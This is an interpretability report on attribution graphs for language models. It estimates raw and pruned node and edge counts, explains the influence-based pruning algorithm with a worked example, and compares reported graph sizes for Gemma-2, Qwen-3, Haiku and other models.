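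*CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether code written by a model is correct, keeps at most 8,192 feature nodes in its graphs of an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B. Its pipeline skips prompts longer than 550 characters, which is nearly 140 tokens at roughly four characters per token. If its per-layer transcoders have about 2,400 active features per token, as estimated earlier for this model, four tokens are enough to reach the cap. A prompt of the maximum length would have about 330,000 active features and more than 25 billion edges between them, but the cap allows at most 34 million feature-to-feature edges.

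Without the cap of 7,500 features per graph, the Qwen-3 graphs would differ much more in edges than in nodes. The 19-token therapist prompt would give roughly 26 million feature-to-feature edges for the 1.7B model and 460 million for the 14B model, about 18 times as many. With the cap, both graphs would have about 14 million of these edges if the retained features were evenly spread, and at most 28 million however they were arranged.

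## What pruning removes and what it keeps

Nobody can read a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it before studying it. Ameisen and colleagues rank every node and edge by its influence on the output and discard the lowest. The size of a pruned graph therefore depends on the cut-off they choose as well as on the model, the prompt and the dictionary.

### The algorithm

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
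2. Divide each edge by the sum of all the edges into the same target, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, where $A_{ts}$ is the normalised edge from source $s$ to target $t$.
3. Add up the strengths of all the paths between each pair of nodes. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so $A$ holds the one-step paths, $A^2$ the two-step paths, and so on:

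$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

4. Score each node by its influence on the outputs. With $p_o$ for the probability of output $o$, this is a weighted average over the output rows of $B$:

$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_{o} p_o\, B_{os}$$

5. Sort the nodes by influence and keep them from the top down until they hold 80% of the total.
6. Recompute $A$ and the influences on the surviving nodes. Score each edge as $A_{ts}$ times the influence of its target (for an output node, use its probability), and keep edges from the top down until they hold 98% of the total score.

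The infinite sum in step 3 causes no trouble, because the graph has no loops and the terms become zero beyond the longest path.

These steps follow the prose of *Circuit Tracing* rather than its pseudocode, which multiplies $B$ by the output probabilities without transposing $B$ first. As printed, the pseudocode would give every node a score of zero, because it adds up paths that start at the outputs, and the graph has no such paths.

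### Five nodes by hand

Suppose a graph has an embedding node E, two features P and Q in an early layer, a feature R in a later layer, and one output with probability 1. The weights are invented, and Q has no direct edge to the output.

| Target | Edges in | After normalising |
|---|---|---|
| P | E: 5 | E: 1 |
| Q | E: 3 | E: 1 |
| R | P: 6, Q: −2, E: 2 | P: 0.6, Q: 0.2, E: 0.2 |
| Output | R: 40, P: 9, E: 1 | R: 0.8, P: 0.18, E: 0.02 |

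R reaches the output only directly, so its influence is 0.8. P has a direct edge of 0.18 and a path through R worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The full list is:

| Node | Calculation | Influence | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.66 + 0.16 | 1.00 | 38% |
| R | 0.8 | 0.80 | 69% |
| P | 0.18 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.66 | 94% |
| Q | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.16 | 100% |

Nodes E, R and P together pass the 80% threshold, so pruning removes Q. The printed pseudocode stops just before the threshold instead of just after it, which would remove P too, but one node hardly matters in a graph with hundreds. Pruning always keeps the output node.

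Removing Q also removes its two edges, leaving six of the original eight. R's inputs are now 0.75 from P and 0.25 from E, which raises P's influence to 0.78. The edge scores are 0.80 for R to the output, 0.78 for E to P, 0.60 for P to R, 0.20 for E to R, 0.18 for P to the output, and 0.02 for E to the output. The first five edges hold more than 98% of the total score, so pruning also removes the edge from E to the output. The pruned graph has four nodes and five edges.

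Q's edge to R is negative, but taking the absolute value makes it count as much as a positive edge of the same size. This is reasonable because suppressing a feature is also an effect, but it means two strong paths can cancel each other out and both still look influential. Ameisen and colleagues mention an alternative that sets negative edges to zero, which would leave Q with no influence.

They also tested whether a feature's influence predicts its effect in the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. So the influence ranking is a decent guide to importance, although 20 prompts is a small sample.

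### Ten times fewer nodes, 500 times fewer edges

Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning with the default thresholds typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and edges by a factor of about 500. These figures vary with prompt length.

Pruning cuts the number of edges by a much larger factor than the number of nodes, but most of the cut in edges comes from removing nodes. Since the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, keeping a tenth of the nodes leaves about a hundredth of the edges. Edge pruning then reduces the remaining edges by a factor of only five (calculated here). This assumes that the surviving nodes are spread over layers and positions much like the original ones. If nearly every pair of surviving nodes could connect, about a fiftieth of the edges would survive node pruning, and edge pruning would have to reduce them by a factor of ten.

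Even a fivefold reduction in edges removes four in every five edges between important nodes, and together the removed edges hold only 2% of the edge score.

Pruning would shrink the ten-token 18L graph from an estimated 1,065 nodes and 249,000 edges to roughly 110 nodes and 500 edges, reducing the edges per node from 234 to about 5. For Haiku on a 30-token prompt, it would reduce about 7,000 feature nodes and the 12 million edges between them to roughly 700 nodes and 25,000 edges. These estimates, all calculated for this report, agree with Ameisen and colleagues' remark that pruned graphs often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

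*DifFRACT* (2026) gives node and edge counts before and after pruning. It applies circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1, which processes the text prompt and the image in two parallel streams. Each graph explains the activation of one feature in either the image or the text stream. The thresholds are again 80% and 98%, applied to each stream separately. The table gives medians over 51 image features and 35 text features.

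| Feature explained | Nodes before | Nodes after | Edges before | Edges after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 900 | 310 | 273,000 | 16,300 |
| Text | 1,010 | 493 | 422,000 | 61,200 |

The image graphs keep 34% of their nodes. If removing nodes were the only cause of edge loss, about 12% of the edges (34% squared) would survive. The actual figure is 6%, so edge pruning halves the number that remain. For the text graphs, the same method predicts 24% and the actual figure is 15%, a further reduction by a factor of 1.6 (calculated here). In both cases, removing nodes accounts for most of the edge loss.

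The reductions are much smaller than those in *Circuit Tracing*, but the graphs are also different. *DifFRACT* merges all nodes for the same feature at different positions before pruning, and it never prunes error nodes. By its measure, removing more than half of the nodes and around nine tenths of the edges loses only about 5% of the explained feature's input on average.

### A share of influence is not a share of nodes

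Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary". They chose them by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. For one acronym prompt, they show what happens when the node threshold changes:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The *completeness score* is the fraction of node inputs that comes from other explained nodes rather than errors, with more weight on the inputs of influential nodes. Pruned nodes count as errors in this score, so it falls as pruning shrinks the graph.

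Removing the first nodes has little effect on completeness. Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04, while going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12. Per node, the later cut lowers completeness about ten times as much (calculated here). There is no obvious point at which to stop pruning. The loosest graph in the table has almost nine times as many nodes as the tightest and, by the square rule, room for about 76 times as many edges.

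The library from Hanna and colleagues uses the same pruning algorithm and lets users choose both thresholds. Its defaults are 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, but the worked example in the paper that introduced it sets the edge threshold to 0.95, which keeps fewer edges than the default.

The fraction of nodes that survive pruning can vary even when the thresholds are fixed. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, for example, the default threshold keeps 50 nodes if those 50 hold 80% of the influence, but 800 if every node has equal influence.

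The FLUX.1 graphs show a milder version of this. The same threshold keeps 34% of the nodes in the image graphs and 49% in the text graphs, because a few strong features dominate the image stream while influence is spread more evenly in the text stream. The image graphs are larger before merging and pruning, with a median of 10,356 nodes against 4,092 for the text graphs, but smaller afterward.

If the larger of two language models has a larger pruned graph, the cause could be that more features are active, that influence is less concentrated, or both, and the pruned count alone isn't enough to determine which.

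### Longer paths have more influence to spread

A node's influence is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. Each step of the walk follows an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's normalised weight. The walk stops when it reaches a node with no inputs, which must be an embedding or an error node.

Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of nodes the walk visits after leaving the output. Each step visits one node, so **total influence equals the average path length**, as long as the output probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. In symbols, where $q_k$ is the combined strength of all the complete paths with $k$ steps,

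$$\sum_s \text{influence}(s) = \sum_k k\, q_k$$

In the five-node graph, the one-step path has a strength of 0.02, the two-step paths have a combined strength of 0.34, and the three-step paths 0.64. The average length is 0.02 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.64 × 3 = 2.62, and the four influences in the table also add up to 2.62. (The identity follows from the definitions and was worked out here. The path lengths that Ameisen and colleagues measure cover only paths that start at embeddings, whereas this average also includes paths that start at error nodes.)

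A node's influence is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. A graph with an average path of six steps has twice as much total influence as one with an average of three, and the threshold requires keeping 80% of that total. If each step spreads over about the same number of nodes, the graph with longer paths needs about twice as many nodes. A deeper model could therefore have a larger pruned graph at the same threshold, provided that its paths are longer.

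The number of nodes in the graph depends on how wide the paths are as well as how long. Three extra steps that each run through a single strong node would add three nodes, while three that each spread over 50 weak nodes could add more than a hundred.

### Graphs that are never complete

Computing the whole graph for a long prompt is wasteful because pruning removes most of it, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph adaptively. They first compute the edges into the output nodes. They then estimate which nodes have the most influence, compute the edges into those, update the estimates, and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes. They count any unexplored node as an error.

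This procedure never builds the full raw graph, so nobody can count its edges directly. The software limit on feature nodes has a similar effect. In the library from Hanna and colleagues, the default limit is 7,500. The 80% threshold then applies to the influence in the part of the graph that was built.

A generous limit on the number of nodes explored mostly excludes nodes that pruning would have removed anyway, so it should barely change the pruned graph. But a tight limit can determine the pruned graph's size. *DifFRACT* normally explores 1,000 nodes per graph, 50 at a time, and replaces the features it didn't explore with "truncation errors". When it raised the limit from 500 to 1,500 on a set of 30 features, the average pruned graph grew from 317 nodes to 652.

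The extra nodes improved accuracy only slightly, raising the rank correlation between predicted influence and the effect of switching features off in the original model from 0.66 to 0.69. Adding many more would be slow, because a complete graph for a feature in a late layer would take on the order of 10,000 backward passes or more, and a graph with a limit of 1,000 already took 30 to 60 minutes on one high-end GPU, including the checks.

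### How stable is a pruned graph?

If the thresholds are arbitrary, it matters how much of the graph would survive a different choice. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) tested this by pruning the same attribution graphs repeatedly with different settings. The graphs came from short factual prompts and used cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

In one analysis of 20 prompts, Parekh used three settings, each looser than the last. Only 625 edges, or 2.5% of all the edges that appeared in any of the graphs, survived all three. About 6,200 more survived two, and the remaining 73% appeared only with the loosest setting. From these figures, the edge counts at each setting are approximately as follows (calculated here):

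| Node threshold | Edge threshold | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 6,800 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 25,000 |

**With the same model, prompt and dictionary, changing the pruning thresholds changes the edge count 40-fold.** The raw graphs of 18L and Haiku on ten tokens differ by only an estimated factor of about seven. Comparing pruned edge counts from two papers that use different thresholds is therefore close to meaningless.

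As a remedy, Parekh proposes keeping a "consensus" graph of the edges that survive every setting. Parekh points out that this achieves nothing with settings like the three above, because the edges that survive all three are those of the strictest graph. To avoid this, Parekh also combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and the reverse, so that no graph contained all the others.

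With nine such settings, two prunings of the same graph had an average overlap of 0.33 on Gemma and 0.35 on Llama. Overlap is the number of edges in both prunings divided by the number in either. Two graphs of equal size with that overlap would share about half their edges. The consensus graph now differed from every individual pruning on 42 of 50 Gemma prompts and all 20 Llama prompts.

The consensus graph seems to contain important nodes. When Parekh copied the activations of its nodes from one prompt into another, the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. This shift was 57% as large as when he copied every node that any setting had kept, compared with 20% for the same number of random nodes. But the size of the consensus graph depends on the settings that go into it. It can't be larger than the smallest graph in the set, and adding a stricter setting can only shrink it, so it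 is more useful for deciding which edges to trust than for measuring how large a model's graph is.

The ranking method also makes a difference. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compared several ways of choosing the most important cross-layer features in the same two models. The methods gave different results when they kept few features, but the gap closed at about 400 or more. One method switched off features one at a time, and most had no effect on the output. On average, only 185 features had any effect in Gemma-2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. By that test, Llama, the smaller and shallower model, has more relevant features, although the two models also have different dictionaries.

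Retraining a transcoder can replace most of the features in a graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With about 256,000 features, only 20% of feature activations came from features with a close match in the other transcoder. With a million features, this fell to 14%. Since these transcoders keep 64 features active per token whatever the seed, the number of nodes needn't change, but most nodes would represent different features.

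The features that do recur between seeds are mostly what Shabalin and Piotrowski call "neuron features", which closely match a single neuron of the original MLP. In late layers, pruning leaves their share of the nodes roughly unchanged. In the last third of Gemma 3 4B's layers, they make up 56–61% of the nodes whether the graph keeps 100 features per token or 10. In early layers, they make up at most a third of the nodes for every transcoder tested, and tighter pruning lowers their share further. A heavily pruned graph should therefore be more reproducible near the output than near the input.

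## Sizes reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma-2 and Qwen-3

Researchers have made thousands of attribution graphs but rarely say how big they are. In their 2025 joint review of circuit tracing, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors count more than 7,000 graphs generated on Neuronpedia alone, but give no node or edge counts for individual graphs. Papers that do mention sizes tend to do so in passing, when explaining why pruning is necessary, or as software settings in an appendix.

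The table below lists reported sizes of attribution graphs for language models. The first two rows come from Ameisen and colleagues. The Gemma-2 rows with a 2.5-million-feature dictionary come from *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), which introduces a way to sort a graph's features into labelled groups automatically. The two hand-picked graphs are public examples from Hanna and colleagues, and we counted their nodes ourselves. The code row comes from *CodeCircuit*, and the Qwen-3 row comes from Hanna and Ameisen. An empty cell means the source gives no figure.

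| Graph | Layers | Dictionary | Prompt | Raw nodes | Raw edges | Pruned nodes | Pruned edges | Thresholds (node / edge) | Cap on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model not named | | CLT | "short" for raw edges | | up to millions | often hundreds | tens of thousands | 0.8 / 0.98 | |
| 18L, acronym | 18 | CLT | | | | 55 | | 0.8 / – | |
| Gemma-2 2B, typical | 26 | CLT, 2.5M | short factual | | | 600–5,000 | | 0.8 / 0.85 | 5,000 |
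| Gemma-2 2B, Dallas | 26 | CLT, 2.5M | 8 tokens | | | 1,182 features | | 0.95 / – | 5,000 |
| Gemma-2 2B, average of 49 US states | 26 | CLT, 2.5M | about 8 tokens | | | 1,253 features | | | 5,000 |
| Gemma-2 2B, Dallas, hand-picked | 26 | unclear | 10 tokens | | | 22 features | | | |
| Gemma-2 2B, Spanish, hand-picked | 26 | PLT | 6 tokens | | | 29 features | | | |
| Gemma-2 2B, code | 26 | PLT | up to about 140 tokens | at most 8,192 features | | | | | 8,192 |
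| Qwen-3 0.6B to 14B | 28–40 | PLT, 163,840 per layer | 19 tokens in one example | at most 7,500 features | | | | 0.8 / 0.98 | 7,500 |

No row gives both node and edge counts for a single graph, so we can't use the table to test the square rule directly. The table omits Parekh's edge counts (625 to 25,000, depending on the thresholds) because they describe an analysis of 20 prompts. It also omits the earlier Gemma 3 estimates because they come from dictionary density, not from graphs.

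### Anthropic's general statements

Ameisen and colleagues give general figures of millions of edges before pruning, and hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after it, but they don't say which model these figures describe.

The statements appear in the acronym example, which is an 18L graph, and the paper's case studies are about 18L, so the figures apply to that model. The case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku are in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The figures probably apply to Haiku as well, but this is an inference from the same team having used the same method on both models.

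"Hundreds of nodes" and "tens of thousands of edges" are consistent with each other, according to calculations made for this report. Two nodes can share at most one edge, so a graph with 10,000 edges needs at least 142 nodes. Only about a quarter of the ordered pairs of nodes can have an edge, which raises the minimum to about 200. If edge pruning then removes four fifths of the remaining edges, as estimated earlier, the graph needs about 450 nodes, and a graph with 30,000 edges would need about 770.

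The acronym graph, the only one whose size Ameisen and colleagues report in detail, is far smaller than the graphs they describe as common. At the default threshold it has 55 nodes and so at most 1,485 edges, and the same reasoning as above suggests the actual number is closer to 150.

Prompt length probably explains much of the gap. If pruning cuts edges by a factor of 500, a pruned graph with 10,000 edges had 5 million before pruning. By the earlier formulas, 18L reaches 5 million edges of all types at about 47 tokens, and Haiku reaches it at 18 or 19 tokens if it has 20 layers. So the description fits a Haiku graph for a single sentence, or an 18L graph for a prompt several times as long as the acronym prompt, which has about eight tokens. These lengths are rough because the factor of 500 varies with prompt length.

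The size of the Haiku graph for a given prompt also depends on the dictionary. The dictionaries range from 300,000 to 30 million features, and the smaller ones would give graphs with more nodes because they have a higher L0.

### Gemma-2 2B with cross-layer transcoders

Hanna and colleagues list three sets of transcoders for Gemma-2 2B: the per-layer set from Gemma Scope and two cross-layer sets of different sizes. A "Gemma-2 graph" could come from any of these. By the earlier estimates, the per-layer graphs have about ten times as many active features as the cross-layer ones.

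Birardi and Paulo used the cross-layer dictionary with 2.5 million features, or about 96,000 per layer. Their prompts all require two steps of factual recall. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, the model has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Other prompts ask for the author of the book in which a character appears, the founder of the company behind a product, or the first name of the artist who made a painting.

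They report that a graph for such a prompt typically has 600 to 5,000 nodes, an eightfold range even though the model and dictionary are the same and the prompts are similar in length. By the square rule, the largest graph would have room for about 70 times as many edges as the smallest (calculated here).

The upper end of the range looks doubtful, though. Birardi and Paulo set the maximum number of feature nodes to 5,000, so the largest graphs may have hit that limit, or the range may simply repeat the setting. If the dictionary has about 230 active features per token, as estimated earlier, a prompt would need about 22 tokens to have 5,000 active features, but their prompts have roughly 8 to 12. Either the dictionary has more active features per token than estimated, or few of their graphs have 5,000 nodes.

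The sizes they give for filtered graphs are also inconsistent. In describing their method, they say that keeping the features that account for 95% of the influence leaves 200 to 700 per graph. But their Dallas graph has 1,182 features after filtering by influence, and the graphs for 49 other US states average 1,253.

A separate comparison in the same paper has much smaller numbers. It sorts the features of the Dallas graph and a similar graph for Oakland, California, by whether they appear in both:

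| Features | Dallas | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| In both graphs, with the same label | 119 | 119 |
| In both graphs, with different labels | 29 | 29 |
| In one graph only | 55 | 62 |
| Total (calculated here) | 203 | 210 |
| Share of the graph's influence (calculated here) | 85% | 82% |

The Dallas graph has 1,182 features in one part of the paper and 203 in another. Birardi and Paulo don't explain the difference, but a stricter filter could produce it. The first count is almost six times the second, and because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of features, it allows about 34 times as many edges. A comparison between Gemma and another model could therefore depend heavily on which count is used.

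The count of 203 features looks more like an ordinary pruned graph than the count of 1,182. Eight tokens with 230 active features each would give about 1,840 feature nodes before pruning. Anthropic's typical reduction would leave about one in ten of these; 203 is 11% and 1,182 is 64%. A graph with 1,182 features could have up to about 380,000 edges between them before edge pruning (calculated here), but Birardi and Paulo don't report edge counts.

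Across all four sets of prompts, Birardi and Paulo found about 8,000 distinct features, or 0.3% of the 2.5 million in the dictionary. The same features recur across graphs, particularly in the early layers.

### Graphs that people pick by hand

Researchers who want to explain a graph usually do more than prune it. On Neuronpedia, users can pin the nodes that seem important and group them into supernodes. Birardi and Paulo cite a report that an experienced user needs about two hours to read one graph this way.

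For the Dallas question, they compare their automatic groups with a hand-made version on Neuronpedia, which they say has 21 features in one place and 22 in another. The link to this graph in Hanna and colleagues lists 22 feature nodes among the pinned nodes. One feature in layer 20 appears twice, at "Dallas" and at "is", so there are only 21 distinct features. Papers seldom specify whether they count feature nodes or distinct features, and the difference could be large in a longer prompt.

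The hand-made graph almost certainly comes from a smaller dictionary, either the Gemma Scope transcoders or the smaller cross-layer set, and not from the 2.5-million-feature dictionary that Hanna and colleagues say they used for their Dallas example. Feature numbers in the larger dictionary should run to about 96,000 in each layer, and some of the features that Birardi and Paulo show from it have numbers above 60,000. All 22 feature nodes in the hand-made graph have numbers below 16,384, which would be next to impossible by chance if they came from that dictionary. The graph also has a slightly different prompt, which begins with "Fact:".

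This matters for the comparison that Birardi and Paulo make:

| Version of the Dallas graph | Features | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Automatic groups | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The *replacement score* is the share of the influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes entirely through the chosen features. The version with 22 times as many features scores only 0.13 higher on completeness and 0.23 higher on replacement, though part of the difference could be due to the dictionaries if the two versions use different ones.

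Birardi and Paulo also tested how well each version could change the model's answers. On prompts about cities in the 49 states other than Texas, they suppressed features for the original state, amplified features from the Dallas graph, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". It did for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the hand-made version. On average, the automatic method amplified 97 features at a time and the hand-made version amplified four. A graph with hundreds of nodes may therefore contain a much smaller set that is enough to control the answer.

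Choosing features by influence alone did much worse. Amplifying the 100 most influential features worked for six states, and amplifying the top 200 worked for one. The comparison was uneven, so this is weaker evidence against pruning, which also ranks nodes by influence, than it may appear. For each state, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the labelled groups and kept the best result, but they amplified the influential features only as a single block. In an earlier run, they also split the influential features by label, and the top 200 then succeeded for 82% of the states. Most of the gap seems to come from being able to leave out unhelpful features, such as those for the city named in the prompt.

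### Gemma-2 2B with per-layer transcoders

The second hand-picked graph in the table does come from the Gemma Scope per-layer transcoders. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), and the model continued it with "baloncesto" (basketball). Their graph has 29 pinned feature nodes in four groups: sports, playing, basketball, and Spanish or other non-English text. The language group is the largest, with 13 nodes. When they reversed the sign of the language features and doubled their strength, the model switched to English.

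At about 2,400 active features per token, this six-token prompt would have around 14,400 feature nodes before any cap or pruning (calculated here). Hanna and colleagues pinned 29 of these, or 0.2%. Those 29 summarize the mechanism well, but their number doesn't indicate the size of the underlying graph, because a person chose how many to keep.

*CodeCircuit* gives only its cap of 8,192 feature nodes, which a long program and a short one would both reach.

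### Llama and GPT-2

Reports on these smaller models are even less specific. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, but they say only that attribution graphs can quickly grow to hundreds of nodes. This agrees with Anthropic's description of pruned graphs, but it is a general remark about the method that doesn't name a model.

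Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 are more useful for interpreting the sizes in the table. A researcher who wants a graph with few features per token can train a very sparse dictionary, or train a denser one and prune harder. To find the best combination, the team trained dictionaries of different densities, pruned the resulting graphs by different amounts, and measured the replacement score each time. Some pruning gave better scores than none, but too much made them worse. They recommend training a dictionary with roughly 5 to 10 times as many active features per token as the final graph should have.

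Anthropic's tenfold reduction is at the upper end of that range. Pruning as advised would leave about 9 to 18 features per token for 18L, which has an L0 of 88, and about 24 to 47 for Haiku, which has an L0 of 235 (calculated here). For a 20-token prompt, the pruned graph would then have 180 to 350 features for 18L and 470 to 940 for Haiku. Both ranges count as "hundreds", so one can't tell from that word alone whether Haiku's graphs are larger.

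All of these figures are for short prompts. Lindsey and colleagues list graphs for thousands of tokens as an open problem, and ask whether a few token positions would dominate them or the computation would spread across many. The answer would determine how much of the raw graph's growth with prompt length remains after pruning.

### Qwen-3 and the limit of 7,500 features

Qwen-3 should be the best test of growth in the table, because Hanna and Ameisen applied one method to five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters. For each model, they made a graph for each of the 1,229 examples in three sets of grammar tasks. That is more than 6,000 graphs (calculated here), not counting those for rhyming couplets.

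The graphs use per-layer transcoders, although Birardi and Paulo mistakenly describe them as cross-layer. Each layer's transcoder has 163,840 features, so the total grows only with depth, from 4.6 million for the 28-layer 1.7B model to 6.6 million for the 40-layer 14B model (calculated here).

Hanna and Ameisen don't report total node or edge counts, and their cap of 7,500 features would hide most of the growth in those totals. The table below shows how much of each graph the cap keeps on the 19-token therapist prompt. The estimates are all calculated here using Shabalin and Piotrowski's single-layer L0 values, as before, and assume that the retained features are evenly spread.

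| Model | Active features | Share kept | Possible edges between features | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 10,000 | 74% | 26 million | 55% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 24,000 | 31% | 147 million | 10% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 30,000 | 25% | 232 million | 6% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 43,000 | 18% | 460 million | 3% |

The 1.7B model reaches the limit at 15 tokens and the 14B model at four, so both reach it on almost any natural prompt, which hides the difference between them.

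The cap saves a lot of memory. At four bytes per entry, a complete table of edges between 43,000 features takes about 7 gigabytes, while one for 7,500 features takes about 0.2 gigabytes (calculated here).

The computing times aren't evidence of larger graphs either. Hanna and Ameisen report that a graph takes seconds to compute for the 0.6B model and a minute or two for the 14B model, but the cap limits every graph to about the same number of backward passes. The extra time presumably comes mostly from each pass taking longer.

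Hanna and Ameisen argue that the features the cap leaves out are unlikely to be important, which would mean the cap does little to distort the pruned graphs. This seems reasonable for the therapist prompt. If pruning keeps a tenth of the active features, as it typically does for Anthropic, the 14B model's pruned graph would have about 4,300 features, well under the cap.

A tenth of the 14B model's active features reaches 7,500 at about 34 tokens, and on longer prompts the cap would remove features that pruning would have kept. The 1.7B model wouldn't reach this point until about 141 tokens (calculated here, with the same assumptions). Some of Hanna and Ameisen's prompts fall between these lengths, including a task of more than 40 tokens in which the model reads a short story about animals, then repeats it before completing the last sentence. On such prompts, the cap could shrink the largest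 model's pruned graph but not the smallest's. This assumes the tenfold reduction that Ameisen and colleagues reported for cross-layer graphs, which may not hold for per-layer ones.

### Planning features in larger Qwen-3 models

Hanna and Ameisen counted one type of feature in models of different sizes. They were studying whether a model plans a word before writing it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "a" or "an" before it can write "accountant". If it has already planned "accountant", it should write "an".

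They called a feature a planning feature if it was active on the last token of the prompt and had a clear link to the planned word. Either the feature had to make that word or its beginning more likely as an output, or the word had to appear in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. They then counted these features on the prompts where "an" was correct. They plot the numbers and describe the pattern in words:

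| Model | Planning features when the model was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | no correct answers | very few |
| 4B and 8B | many | far fewer |
| 14B | many | slightly fewer |

The two smallest models always chose "a", so they had no correct answers on these prompts.

The rise in planning features with model size is hard to interpret because larger Qwen-3 models have more active features of every kind. If planning features made up the same share of active features in the 1.7B and 14B models, the 14B model would still have about four times as many planning features. Part of the growth could therefore come from denser dictionaries.

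The results for the 4B and 8B models are stronger evidence. Each model uses the same dictionary for every prompt, so the dictionary's density can't explain why planning features were much scarcer when the model chose the wrong word. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models fail at least partly because they activate too few planning features. The models did much better on the "an" prompts when Hanna and Ameisen boosted the active planning features to five times their usual strength.

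Hanna and Ameisen also measured the share of influence that passes through planning features, which is a fairer way to compare models because a denser dictionary doesn't automatically raise it. The share was small in every model, but on the "an" prompts it tended to be larger when the model was right. They suggest that most of the influence goes through features that promote articles in general without favouring "a" or "an". Planning features could therefore multiply without making up much of the graph.

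The number of planning features also depends on the task. Hanna and Ameisen found far fewer active planning features when the model had to choose between "el" and "la" before a Spanish noun, even though the prompts had almost the same format as the English ones. In a counting task, features for the number 1 appeared more often than features for larger numbers. Hanna and Ameisen couldn't tell whether the model represents larger numbers differently or whether the transcoders had failed to learn the missing features.

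## What greater depth does to a graph

Doubling a model's depth roughly quadruples the number of decoder matrices in a standard cross-layer transcoder (CLT), but it doesn't necessarily increase the number of edges in the attribution graph. The matrices are part of the dictionary and are the same for every prompt, while an edge connects two features that are active on one particular prompt.

Greater depth can also vastly increase the number of *paths*, the routes along the edges from a prompt token to the output, even when the number of nodes stays fixed.

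### Matrices, edges and paths

A CLT with $L$ layers has $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices. The 17 transcoder layers of 18L have 153, and 34 layers would have 595. Lindsey and colleagues report that these matrices take up most of the memory during training.

This burden affects which graphs exist. Hanna and colleagues list open CLTs only for Gemma-2 2B and a 1B Llama model, which have 26 and 16 layers. For the Qwen-3 models, which have 28 to 40 layers, they list only per-layer transcoders (PLTs). The deeper open models therefore tend to have PLTs, which produce graphs with more nodes, so someone comparing their graphs with those of shallower models could easily mistake an effect of the dictionary for an effect of depth.

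Extra decoder matrices add no edges. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the number of edges only if each layer keeps the same number of active features, as in the earlier example with 20 per layer. If the total number of active features stays fixed, the number of edges barely increases.

Greater depth can add paths to a graph without adding features. Suppose a graph has two features, P and Q, active at the same token position and in the same layer. There are three paths from the embedding to the output: through P, through Q, and through neither. If Q moves to a later layer, a fourth path appears, through P and then Q.

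In general, with $n$ active features at each of $L$ layers, a path can go through any one of the $n$ features at a layer or skip that layer. It has $1 + n$ options each time, so

$$\text{paths} = (1+n)^L$$

The table applies this to 88 active features at a single token position, spread evenly over 17 layers and then over 34. 18L's largest CLT has an average of 88 active features. All the figures in the table were calculated for this report.

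| Quantity | 17 layers | 34 layers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder matrices in the CLT | 153 | 595 | 3.9-fold |
| Feature nodes | 88 | 88 | none |
| Feature-to-feature edges | 3,640 | 3,760 | 3% |
| Paths from embedding to output | 3 × 10¹³ | 7 × 10¹⁸ | more than 200,000-fold |

Once each of the 88 features has its own layer, any selection of them forms a path, which gives 2⁸⁸ or about 3 × 10²⁶ paths. Adding more layers doesn't increase this number unless more features become active. If the number of features per layer is fixed instead, the number of paths grows without limit, and doubling the depth squares it.

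The pruning algorithm uses a matrix inverse to add up the strengths of all the paths at once, so nobody has to list them, and the amount of computation depends on the number of nodes. Most of the paths have almost no influence.

### How long the influential paths are

If every path counted equally, the average path in the 17-layer example would pass through about 14 features, by this report's calculation. Ameisen and colleagues instead weight each path by its strength, as they do in pruning. By that measure, the paths in 18L are short.

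One comparison used a CLT and a set of PLTs, each with 10 million features in total. It includes exact figures for two prompts: an analogy about capital cities, and "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone".

| Measure on 18L | Prompt | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | capital analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | "telephone" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
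| Replacement score | "telephone" | 0.61 | 0.37 |

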